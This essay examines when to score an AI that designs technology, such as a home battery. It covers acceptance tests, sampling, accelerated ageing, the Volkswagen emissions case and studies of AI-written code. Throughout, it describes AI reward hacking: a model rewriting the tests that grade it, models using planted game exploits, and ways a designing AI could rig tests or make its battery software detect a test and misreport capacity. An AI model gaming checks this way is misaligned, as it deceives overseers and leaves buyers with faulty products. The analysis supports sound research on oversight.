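# Rewarding an AI for a technology whose success is only visible after deployment

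## Two moments at which a technology can be judged

People now ask AI systems to design things such as batteries, drugs and software. They can test a design at delivery, when the AI hands over the finished work, or judge it after deployment by how it performed over months or years of use. This judgement determines whether the buyer accepts the product, and developers can also use it to train the AI, which changes how the system approaches its next job.

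A design judged before deployment can pass its tests and then fail in use. But if the judgement waits for the results of use, an AI can also score well by changing the world or the records to make a poor design look like a success.

### Reward and reward hacking

Developers turn the judgement into a reward, a score they use to train an AI system or to choose between systems. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Selection is a cruder way to favour that behaviour, in which developers run several versions of a system and keep only the one with the best scores.

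Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report on advanced AI, points out that rewards give information to the training algorithm and need not be anything the trained system values. A model may not even know its score. Saying that a reward makes some behaviour worthwhile therefore means, at a minimum, that an AI behaving that way will score higher and that training will strengthen the behaviour. A capable model may also work out what scores well and aim for it, but the problem arises even if it never does.

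A score reflects only what the procedure measures, which is usually a stand-in for the real goal. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) likewise stand in for working code. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Specification gaming is a broader term for any case where a system satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its point. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement itself.

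*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks in a setting where it could rewrite the tests that graded it. Without being prompted to, the model tried to tamper with the tests early in training and failed. It then solved the problems honestly for a while before tampering again, this time successfully. Anyone who had stopped watching during the honest period would have concluded that the tampering was over.

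The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesises that reward hacking keeps happening because a reward compresses the many dimensions of what people want into very few. Strong optimisation then exploits the differences between the reward and what people want. This hypothesis fits the examples. Rogero adds that recent evidence shows more capable models hacking in more sophisticated ways, and that the cheating also occurs outside tests, which is a reason to doubt that a buyer could end the problem just by no longer relying on tests.

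### A home battery that should last five years

Suppose a housing company asks an AI system to design a home battery that stores solar power or cheap night-time electricity for use in the evening. The company wants at least 90% of the units to keep 80% of their capacity for five years. If it installs 1,000 batteries of ten kilowatt-hours each, at least 900 must still hold eight kilowatt-hours after five years. (All figures for the home battery are illustrative.) The target applies to the fleet as a whole, so the design can meet it even if 100 households end up with a bad battery.

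Regulators already hold car makers to a similar requirement, and do not rely only on tests of new cars to judge battery durability. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 22*, a summary of the United Nations rule on battery durability in electric vehicles, a passenger car's battery must retain 80% of its certified energy for five years or 100,000 kilometres, and 70% for eight years or 160,000 kilometres. Manufacturers must also install a monitor that tracks this percentage for the life of the vehicle.

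The housing company could reward the AI at delivery. Engineers build some units to the design and run acceptance tests, which the parties agree on in advance and the battery must pass before the company takes it. The AI gets its score within weeks or months, but slow ageing is hard to measure in that time. If capacity fades at a steady rate, a battery that just meets the target loses four percentage points a year, or one point in three months of ordinary use. A design on course for 70% at year five would lose one and a half points in the same three months. Testers therefore have to speed up the ageing or rely heavily on small differences, and the number of units they test limits how sure they can be about the 90%.

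The company could instead wait and give an outcome reward, which depends on how the technology performs after deployment. The AI delivers its design in 2027, installers put the batteries into 1,000 homes that year, and in 2032 somebody counts how many still hold eight kilowatt-hours. The count comes from the field record, the data people use to judge the deployed technology, such as the capacity readings that each unit's software sends to the manufacturer. This record can differ from the actual performance. If a unit's sensor reads too high, the data can show enough capacity even though the household runs out of stored power at nine in the evening.

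An overseer (the person, group or system that assigns the reward) can also reward the AI without measuring any result. The overseer studies the design and the reasoning behind it, forecasts how useful the technology will be, and bases an approval reward on that forecast. This also avoids waiting until 2032, but the reward is only as accurate as the overseer's forecast.

### What counts as success

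People who disagree about when to judge the battery may mean different things by "success". The word can refer to a property of the product, its performance in use, or the benefit to its owners.

A property of the product can be stated as a conditional claim, such as "if cells built to this design are charged and discharged once a day at 25 °C, they will keep 80% of their capacity for five years." The design and manufacturing determine whether this claim is true. Testers may not know whether it is true at delivery, but nothing a household does in 2029 will change that.

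Performance in use is how the batteries do in the 1,000 homes, and it depends on other people as well as the designer. Lithium-ion cells age faster in heat, so an installer who mounts the unit on a sun-facing wall shortens its life. Some owners will run the battery through two full cycles a day, and others will hardly use it. The car rule has a distance limit that caps how much wear counts against the design, but the housing company's target has no such cap. A regulator worried about fires may order every unit to charge to no more than 90%, which immediately cuts usable capacity. A rival energy firm may pay households to lend their batteries to the grid, which adds wear. Suppose the design is sound and 850 units do well, but installers put the other 150 in hot garages, where they drop to 75%. The fleet then misses its target, even though the same cells would have met it in cooler rooms.

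Whether users benefit also depends on other factors. Say a battery costs €6,000 and saves its owner €1,200 a year by storing cheap electricity, so it pays for itself in five years. If the regulator then approves a tariff that halves the gap between day and night prices, the saving falls to €600 a year and the payback takes ten years, even though the battery works as well as before. The purchase would also look poor if a competitor sold a model at half the price. And owners can be content with a product that serves them badly. Drexler warns that even systems that provide what people think they want can be harmful, and compares them to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of health.

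An acceptance test is meant to measure a property of the product. An outcome reward depends on the product's performance in use, or on its benefit if the company defines the outcome in terms of bills and satisfaction. The reward therefore varies with things the AI did not design. Some of these are luck, such as a run of hot summers, but others are the actions of installers, owners, regulators and rivals, whom an AI might influence. This gives the AI a second way to get a high score, which is to shape the outcome by changing the surroundings, the people or the field record without changing the battery.

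### The case for keeping the task finite

One response is to judge only the product and end the AI's task there. Drexler makes the fullest argument for this approach. His report describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a particular job, rather than a single agent with long-run goals of its own. In a summary of the report, Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translation is the standard example, since the job ends when the text is done, however capable the translator is. Drexler puts engineering design in the same class, describing it as the use of limited materials, time and money for limited ends.

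If the objective counts only effects within a certain scope and period, optimisation does not favour remote or long-term effects, because they add nothing to the score. If it also subtracts points for resource use and for side effects that people care about, stronger optimisation works against both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that gathering resources and guarding against shutdown would help with a wide range of goals. But they help only with goals that reach into the future, and would be wasted effort for a job that ends on Friday. If an AI's score for the battery becomes final when the acceptance tests finish, what installers do in 2029 cannot raise that score.

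Drexler's scheme also covers what happens in 2029. Monitoring and upgrading deployed products are further tasks, each with its own limits, and experience from the field informs later designs. How harmless this feedback is depends on how it is used. The design task stays finite if engineers use the feedback to write better tests, but if the fleet's results are used to score the AI that designed it, that AI is again being rewarded for outcomes after deployment.

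A "bounded" task can also last for years. A task whose reward arrives after five years, in 2032, still fits the definition of a service, and the period that counts then includes five years of decisions by installers, owners and regulators. Drexler's argument therefore supports short tasks much better than tasks that are merely finite.

Limiting the AI's work also doesn't limit the consequences of that work. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety, asked why a planning service asked to cure cancer could not return a plan that causes human extinction along the way. Shah conceded that the dangerous steps could then be in the plan, and thought they would be easier to deal with there, but could not really explain why. A battery design is a much simpler plan, but it also takes effect only after the AI has finished.

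Reward hacking can also occur on bounded tasks, such as the one given to the coding model that rewrote its own tests. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler repeats that finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended objective, but lists reward hacking among the real risks that remain.

The housing company buying the batteries wants them to still work in year four, and a finite task assures it of that only as far as the tests predict year-four performance. If the cells have a slow chemical fault that no test detects, the AI still earns its reward, the company ends up with 1,000 failing batteries, and training reinforces whatever design habits produced them. Only use in the field can reveal such a fault, so the outcome reward remains appealing despite its problems.

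Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They place AI systems on a spectrum between supervising outcomes, where developers optimise a system on how well its results turn out, and supervising process, where they judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on the basis of process, because they understood its modules and deployment plan and had not watched similar telescopes succeed. An AI that advises a business could be trained on eventual returns, and so learn actions that look good in hindsight, or trained to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer to supervise process, because outcomes for long-range tasks are expensive or impossible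 to collect and because a capable system will eventually game any outcome measure. They admit that developers are drawn towards outcomes, since training a whole system on a single metric will almost always improve that metric. They place Drexler's services in between, because the services have clearly defined roles on the large scale but are trained on outcomes within each role. The home battery does not fit neatly on the spectrum. An approval reward is towards the process end, but an acceptance test already supervises a very early outcome, so moving the reward from delivery to year five is still outcome supervision, with more of the battery's effects on the world counted in the outcome.

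## Building acceptance tests for delivery

Engineers often have to accept a product years before anyone can know how long it will last, and they have a standard procedure for this. The buyer turns its needs into measurable requirements, chooses a test for each one and sets the pass marks before work starts. Testers then check the product at the factory and again where it will operate, and a few ordinary users try it out. The housing company can follow the same steps for its home battery, as long as the AI designing the battery takes no part in the tests.

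### Requirements and pass marks

Nobody can test whether a battery "lasts" without knowing how much capacity it must keep, for how long and under what use. The US Department of Energy's *Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Technical Specifications* (2026), a template for federal agencies that buy large batteries, sets requirements specific enough to check. The battery must keep at least 70% of its nominal capacity for ten years or until it has handled an agreed amount of energy, whichever comes first. It must also return more than 70% of the electricity that goes in, after losses to heat and to its own equipment. A tester can check this with one full charge and discharge.

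The housing company's target still has no cap on wear, so the company should add a similar energy limit before testing. A limit of 18,000 kilowatt-hours per unit would allow about one full discharge a day for five years.

The company then chooses how to check each requirement. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the space agency's systems engineering handbook, lists four methods. Inspection means looking at the product or its drawings, and demonstration means operating it to show that it can do something. A test collects detailed measurements under controlled conditions. Analysis uses calculation or simulation, usually because no finished product exists yet. Tests use the most resources, so the company would save them for requirements that it cannot check by looking. Its plan might contain these entries (all illustrative):

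| Requirement | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A new unit stores ten kilowatt-hours | Test of every unit | Each unit delivers ten kilowatt-hours through the tester's own meter |
| 90% of units keep 80% of capacity for five years | Accelerated ageing test of a sample | All 29 sampled units still deliver eight kilowatt-hours |
| Owners can shut the unit down in an emergency | Demonstration | Ten out of ten householders manage it within a minute |
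| Warning labels survive outdoors | Inspection after weathering | Every label is legible |
| Cells stay cool in a heatwave | Analysis | Simulated cell temperature stays below 45 °C in the hottest week on record |

The contract should state the pass marks. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, advises buyers to write the test plan into the contract when they order the system. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), an international standard for acceptance tests, likewise calls for a test plan and a schedule before each test. It is meant to settle who is responsible for what, which owners, buyers and vendors otherwise discuss at length.

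Setting the pass mark before testing also prevents statistical bias, because nobody can choose it to fit the result. If the sampled batteries finish at 78% and there is no agreed mark, somebody will argue that 75% is good enough. Under NASA's procedure, testers who get an unexpected result stop, write a report and find out whether the product or the test was at fault. They can justify another run if a sensor broke, but not just because the result was disappointing.

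Even a complete list of requirements can describe the wrong product. NASA therefore separates verification, which checks the product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what the customer wanted where they will use it. If the requirements set no noise limit, a battery could meet all of them and still be useless in a small flat because its fan keeps people awake.

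### Factory, site and trial

An earlier edition of the standard, IEC (2006), sets out the usual order: the vendor's own tests, the buyer's factory test, shipment, installation and a test on site. The vendor must finish its tests and hand over the reports before the factory test begins.

Faults are cheapest to fix at the factory. Under the Department of Energy's template, the supplier tests the main components there, then the assembled system in all its main modes of operation, and the buyer's engineers may watch. *Energy Storage System Commissioning* (Schoenung, Borneo and Schenkman, 2021) recommends testing the battery, power electronics and control software together at this stage if possible, even when different firms made them.

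For products made in quantity, NASA distinguishes qualifying a design from accepting a unit. Engineers qualify a design once, by testing it at the extremes of heat, cold and other conditions it may encounter. They then run fewer tests on every unit to show that the factory built it to that design. The housing company would put a sample of units through the long ageing test and give all 1,000 a short capacity check.

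The AI designed the battery but did not build it, so its score should reflect design faults and not assembly mistakes. If one unit fails its capacity check because a worker left a connector loose, the score should not change. If the connector is so awkward that workers often leave it loose, the design is at fault. The sample for the ageing test should therefore come off the ordinary production line, because this kind of fault would not show up in units that the best engineers assembled by hand.

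Schoenung and colleagues describe on-site testing that begins with the individual parts. The team measures insulation resistance, checks that the bolts are tight and tests the alarms, then puts a yellow tag on equipment that is ready to run but still belongs to the contractor. Next it starts the whole system and records its capacity and charging time as a baseline for later readings. Finally it connects the battery to the grid and has it perform every job the owner bought it for. A blue tag then marks the handover. The owner may later cut the grid connection deliberately to see whether the system fails safely.

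The Department of Energy's template includes one full charge and discharge in the final site test, after which the agency has ten business days to accept or reject the system. One cycle can show that a battery works, but it gives almost no information about how the battery will age over ten years. The template covers that risk with a warranty. Apart from the warranty, acceptance is final except in cases of fraud, mistakes so gross that they amount to fraud, and latent defects, which are faults that existed at delivery but that nobody could see.

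The template also strongly recommends an outside commissioning agent who follows the project from design to acceptance. Independent laboratories do similar work. *Sandia Third-Party Witness Test of UniEnergy Technologies 1 MW / 3.2 MWh* (2015) describes how Sandia National Laboratories checked a large flow battery against its specification through tests, a document review and a physical inspection.

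The limited trial comes last. NASA describes validation as testing under realistic conditions, with typical users. The housing company might install 50 units in ordinary homes for six months, including a winter, and choose homes that differ in size, climate and battery location. The trial could uncover problems such as installers misreading the wiring diagram or owners switching the unit off because of the fan. Ageing is too slow to measure well in six months, so the trial would provide little information about it.

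### What a sample of units can show

One battery that passes the ageing test is weak evidence about the other 1,000. According to iTeh Standards' *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing*, a test plan must set the number of units, the length of service, the reliability target and the confidence level. The housing company has already chosen five years of service and a reliability target of 90% of units. If it also chooses a confidence level of 95%, it can calculate how many units to test.

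Let *p* be the share of all units that would fail. If testers pick *n* units at random and the units fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company wants a bad design, with *p* at 10% or more, to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. The borderline case is

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.1 the answer is 28.4, so the company needs 29 units. If all 29 pass, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of units would fail. The same formula gives 299 units for "fewer than 1%" and 2,995 units for "fewer than 0.1%". Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires testing about ten times as many units.

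For larger samples with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out a risk above roughly 3%, but cannot conclude that the risk is zero. Likewise, if none of the 50 trial homes has a fault in six months, up to about 6% of homes could still have one.

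Sampling is impractical for very rare failures. To show that fewer than one battery in 10,000 catches fire, the company would have to test about 30,000 units, thirty times as many as it plans to install. Engineers instead test for fire risk by deliberately making a cell overheat and checking whether the overheating spreads. The Department of Energy's template includes a standard test of this kind.

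Requiring all 29 units to pass can also lead the company to reject a good design. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, half of what the company would tolerate. The chance that all 29 units pass is 0.95^29, or about 23%, so the company would usually reject this acceptable design. It could allow one failure, but it would then have to test 46 units to keep the same 95% confidence.

"95% confidence" means that a design at the 10% failure limit passes about one time in twenty. It does not give the probability that a particular design is good. This matters more with an AI than with a human engineering firm, because an AI can easily produce many designs. If it submits 20 designs that each have a 10% failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The company can limit the number of submissions or retest any passing design on new units.

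### Fitting five years into seven months

The calculation assumes that testers can tell whether a unit would survive for five years, which they must find out in much less time. The usual method is to heat the battery. Chemical reactions run faster at higher temperatures, and many kinds of ageing are chemical reactions. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the standard formula, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius, for how many times faster a product ages in the test than in use:

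acceleration factor = exp[ *E* × (11,605/*T*use − 11,605/*T*test) ]

Both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). *E*, the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), describes how strongly the reaction responds to temperature. The constant converts between kelvin and electronvolts.

Suppose the battery will hang in rooms at 25 °C and the laboratory tests it at 55 °C. In the Arrhenius equation, 1/kT is 38.92 per eV at the lower temperature and 35.36 per eV at the higher one, a difference of 3.56. Multiplying this by an activation energy of 0.6 eV gives an exponent of about 2.14, which means the battery ages about 8.5 times faster in the laboratory. Five years of ageing then take about seven months.

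If the true activation energy is 0.4 eV, however, the factor is only about 4.2, and the same seven months cover about two and a half years of use, half of what the company meant to test. All 29 batteries might pass, with no sign in the laboratory that anything was wrong. Testing 2,995 would not help, because each would have aged by the same two and a half years. Covering the full five years at 0.4 eV would take more than fourteen months.

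Escobar and Meeker show how much this uncertainty can matter with the example of a glued electronic component designed to work at 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. Experience with the product put the activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor could be anything from 12.9 to 46.4.

The company can reduce the uncertainty by ageing batteries at several temperatures. Cells at 55 °C should age about 1.9 times as fast as cells at 45 °C if the activation energy is 0.6 eV, but only about 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.4 eV. Measuring how much capacity each unit loses, rather than just whether it passes, helps to show which value is right. But the test gives the least information about the temperatures at which customers will use the batteries. In one set of data that Escobar and Meeker discuss, 14 of 15 electronic devices failed at 80 °C, 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, and none of 30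 failed at 10 °C, their intended operating temperature.

Heat also speeds up only part of the ageing, because a home battery wears out through use as well as time. Five years of daily use means more than 1,800 charging cycles, so the laboratory has to run about eight and a half a day to fit them into seven months. Raising the rate of use is a normal way to shorten a test. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing that lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week and about 10 months at 112. But they warn that very rapid cycling can heat a product and change how it fails. A battery that charges and discharges almost without a break may run hotter than the 55 °C set on the laboratory's thermostat.

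The test must also produce the same kind of failure as ordinary use. The Arrhenius formula describes a single dominant reaction, but a battery with two competing reactions may age mainly through one at 55 °C and the other at 25 °C. In a study of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers first included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

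These are all reasons to keep the acceleration moderate. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer Ralph Evans, who thought acceleration factors of ten reasonable and called much larger ones "figments of the imagination". The housing company's factor of 8.5 is within that limit. To get an answer in one month, a laboratory would need a factor of 60 and would have to heat the batteries to about 88 °C, even with the more favourable activation energy.

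### Why an early and final score suits an AI

Acceptance tests were developed for human suppliers, but they have particular advantages when an AI is the designer and the test result becomes its reward. The score arrives within months, which avoids most of the problems of rewards delayed by years. The criterion is also public, so the company, the AI's developers and outside experts can debate it before anyone depends on it.

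The most important advantage, which Drexler's bounded tasks also offer, is that nothing that happens after the test can change the score. But the score can still change between delivery and the end of the test. If the ageing test takes seven months, the AI could raise its score during that time by interfering with the laboratory.

The advantages therefore hold only if the AI does not write, run or influence the test. Ordinary engineering practice does not keep suppliers out of testing in this way. Under the Department of Energy's template, the contractor drafts the factory test specification and the commissioning plan, and the agency reviews them. NASA notes that the developer of a product often carries out the verification. These arrangements work tolerably well between firms because somebody can witness the test, the supplier has a reputation to lose, and a court can punish fraud years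 later. An AI whose reward is final has no comparable reason to avoid rigging the test.

The AI could influence the test in ways that are easy to overlook. In the template, testers measure efficiency under standard conditions that the manufacturer specifies, so if the AI specified them, it could choose conditions that suit its design. If it supplied the activation energy, it could halve the length of service that the test covers by writing 0.6 instead of 0.4. The battery's own software, which the AI may have written, should not measure the capacity, and the AI should not choose which units go to the laboratory. The company can let the AI see the pass marks while an independent laboratory draws the sample, sets the temperatures and reads its own meters.

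This separation makes the score harder to manipulate, but it doesn't make the test better at predicting how the battery will perform in a home.

The template makes exceptions for hidden defects and warranty claims. If a fault appears in year three, the housing company can claim its money back from the manufacturer without reopening the AI's score. Reopening the score would turn it back into an outcome reward.

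### Simulators and laboratory twins

A test that takes seven months and uses 29 batteries is fast enough for deciding whether to accept a product but far too slow for training an AI, which may need thousands of scored attempts. Developers therefore use programs that can judge a design in seconds. NASA counts simulation as a form of analysis, and recent research has used simulation to score AI systems automatically.

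In *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), an AI runs experiments on a hidden system and then commits to an answer. Some answers are designs, such as a controller for a machine, a chemical process or a recipe for separating a mixture. A program simulates each design on the true system and awards one point if it meets the published tolerances and none otherwise. The AI sees the complete scoring rule from the start, but not the specific problems in the final evaluation, which come from a secret key.

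Lorup also checks the tests themselves. It includes a difficulty level only if an ideal solver succeeds on at least 75% of 64 trial problems, the best plausible method that skips the reasoning succeeds on at most 25%, and each known shortcut succeeds on at most 35%. Before judging the AI's battery, the housing company could similarly put two old battery models through the same seven months, one with a good record and one with a known ageing fault, and conclude that the test is too weak if the faulty one passes.

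On 84 withheld problems from the harder levels, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 with its default settings and 57 with its maximum reasoning effort, while the ideal solver solved 79. These problems include puzzles and fault-finding as well as designs, so the scores don't measure engineering alone. Lorup also used quick automatic scores for training. In a separate study on simulated laboratory work, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success on unseen problems from 22% to 72%.

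An earlier benchmark, BoxingGym (2025), judged how well an AI designs experiments. As Lorup describes it, the benchmark scores an experiment by how much information it should yield, and scores the AI's explanation of the results by whether a second AI can use it to make predictions.

A simulator's realism is limited by its rules. To try to get closer to reality, *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) builds "twins" of real laboratories from their notebooks and raw data. The tested AI designs an experiment and describes it in ordinary language. A second AI, acting as the laboratory, looks up the result in the records or calculates it with programs fitted to that laboratory's measurements. A third AI then compares the tested AI's final report with what the real laboratory later found.

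Across 52 tasks, the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 points out of 100. Replaying a solution from the laboratory's records averaged 97.8, so the tasks were solvable. The twins were also fairly accurate. When Wan and Zhu hid some real measurements and used the twins to predict them, the median error was 2.47%.

The three roles in TwinLab-Bench come close to the separation that the housing company needs. The designer cannot see the hidden answers or the marking scheme, and it cannot produce its own readings. Wan and Zhu report that the twin blocked all nine attempts to exploit it, which is encouraging but limited evidence. By the same arithmetic as for the batteries, nine failures out of nine are compatible with a success rate of up to 28%, and a capable AI would not choose its attempts at random. The judge is also a language model that reads the designer's own report, so the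 designer might influence it through wording. Lorup's program avoids this problem because it only simulates the design.

A simulator could test designs for the home battery under thousands of household routines and climates before anyone builds a cell, but it would be least reliable at predicting ageing. The calculations in TwinLab-Bench extend the records only to nearby conditions, and if neither the records nor the scientific literature can determine a quantity, the twin reports that it has reached a limit of the simulation. If the AI proposed a new chemistry, a battery twin based on existing cells would quickly reach that limit, and the company would have to go back to ageing real batteries in a hot room.

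## How designs pass the test and fail in use

Suppose all 29 sampled batteries leave the hot room with more than eight kilowatt-hours of capacity. The housing company installs the design in 1,000 homes, and by the fourth year 300 units have dropped below that mark. A small sample sometimes misses a bad design by chance, but there are other possible explanations that a larger sample would not have ruled out.

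### Three ways a pass can mislead

A test can leave out something that matters. If the laboratory air is dry and many of the homes are damp, the terminals may corrode in use even though every laboratory unit stayed clean. Repeating the test, however carefully, will give the same result. The fault appears only when somebody measures something the test didn't. Designs that failed the test are about as likely to have the fault as designs that passed.

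A design can also fit the test conditions too closely. The battery really does keep its capacity in the laboratory, but it keeps much less of it when testers change something that should hardly matter, such as letting the cells rest for an hour between cycles.

The designer can also alter the test. For example, the battery's software might report 8.2 kilowatt-hours when the cells hold only 7.5. This result is wrong even under laboratory conditions, so an independent team that tests the same units with its own meter will get a different number.

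### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A family of Volkswagen diesel cars is the best-documented example of a product fitted to its test. The United States tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that can worsen asthma, and carmakers had to comply fully by the 2007 model year. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it accepted as true the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. According to this statement, supervisors in engine development realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that met the new limit and would still attract enough American buyers. Instead, they had engineers write software to recognise the official test.

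The test was easy to recognise because the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follows a published schedule of speeds. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the American regulator, as saying that the software sensed the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran in "dyno mode" and met the emissions limit. On the road it used a "street mode" with much weaker emission controls. Some engineers objected in autumn 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

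Weaker emissions controls made the cars easier to sell. The larger 3.0-litre engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Injecting less of it on the road meant the cars could use a smaller tank, which left more room for luggage.

In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the cars with the smaller engine. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could withstand for long periods. They changed the software so that cars started in street mode, and improved its detection of the test by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the update on cars already on the road during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement. If the engineers were right, regulators had certified the cars in a mode that the hardware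 could not sustain.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them after reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between California and Washington State.

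One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the five routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. On the dynamometer, the same cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit or less. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the researchers had warmed them up before the road tests. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on mountain roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, identifies a BMW that met the targets and concludes that compliance was technically feasible.

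Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars and drew no conclusions about other vehicles. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with high emissions as Volkswagens. By then regulators had spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company had blamed driving patterns and technical issues. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016), lawmakers said that the company recalled nearly half a million cars in December 2014, and that California's regulator found the repaired cars still exceeded the limit. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the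 road than in tests. Two weeks later the company admitted to the software.

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, and they emitted up to 40 times what the standard allows. Volkswagen reportedly installed it in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

Volkswagen's cars really did run clean on the rollers in the official test, and nobody had tampered with the instruments, so repeating the test would have produced another pass. Only what the Congressional Research Service calls "nonstandard testing" exposed them. American rules already required tests of cars after production, but manufacturers ran that programme themselves, and EPA's own laboratory checked only a few dozen vehicles a year. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would start screening for software that cheated the test.

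The home battery also runs on software, which could easily recognise the ageing test. The test keeps the battery at 55 °C and puts it through eight and a half cycles a day, conditions that are unlikely in a home. During the test, the software could charge the cells less fully, which slows their ageing, and then allow a full charge for the final capacity check. Even an independent meter would confirm the result. The housing company would be more likely to notice if the laboratory varied the temperature and charging pattern without telling the designer.

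### Code that passes its tests but not its review

A product can pass its tests and still disappoint its users even if its designers, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, didn't set out to cheat. The best measurements of this come from AI-written software. Researchers usually score it with automatic tests that check whether a program gives the right results. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read, document and modify the code.

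METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is ready to use. In one comparison, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. About 38% of the model's attempts passed tests it could not see, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

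Four of those 15 attempts had passed every automatic test. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that repairing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a human had needed for a whole task. About three in four attempts had formatting problems, whether or not the code had passed. Four passing attempts are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern we would expect when a test leaves something out.

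METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison based on a popular benchmark of 500 real software problems. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems. The solutions came from five models, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution, and METR asked them not to reject code for lacking its own tests.

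Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so that a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

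These figures do not show what AI can achieve with help. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The automatic scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores over that period, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference is no longer statistically significant when only the leading models are included.

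Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. In this sample, the tests were much more likely to pass bad code than to fail good code. If AI developers used these tests as a reward, maintainers would send back about half of the rewarded solutions.

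A maintainer's review covers more than the automatic tests, but it comes too early to show whether the code would cause trouble after a year of use.

### Tampering, and monitors that try to catch it

METR hid its tests from the model, but in several runs the model found the human solution on the internet, so METR had to exclude those runs. Other researchers have left such opportunities open to see how often models take them.

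*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted exploits in text-based games such as Wordle and Battleship. These included a file with the answer, bugs in the game's code, and ways to read or edit the opponent's instructions. A program recorded every use of an exploit. Across 12 models and 21 games, an average of 17.2% of three-game sessions included at least one use, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The program counted any opening of the answer file, so some of these cases may have been exploration rather than cheating.

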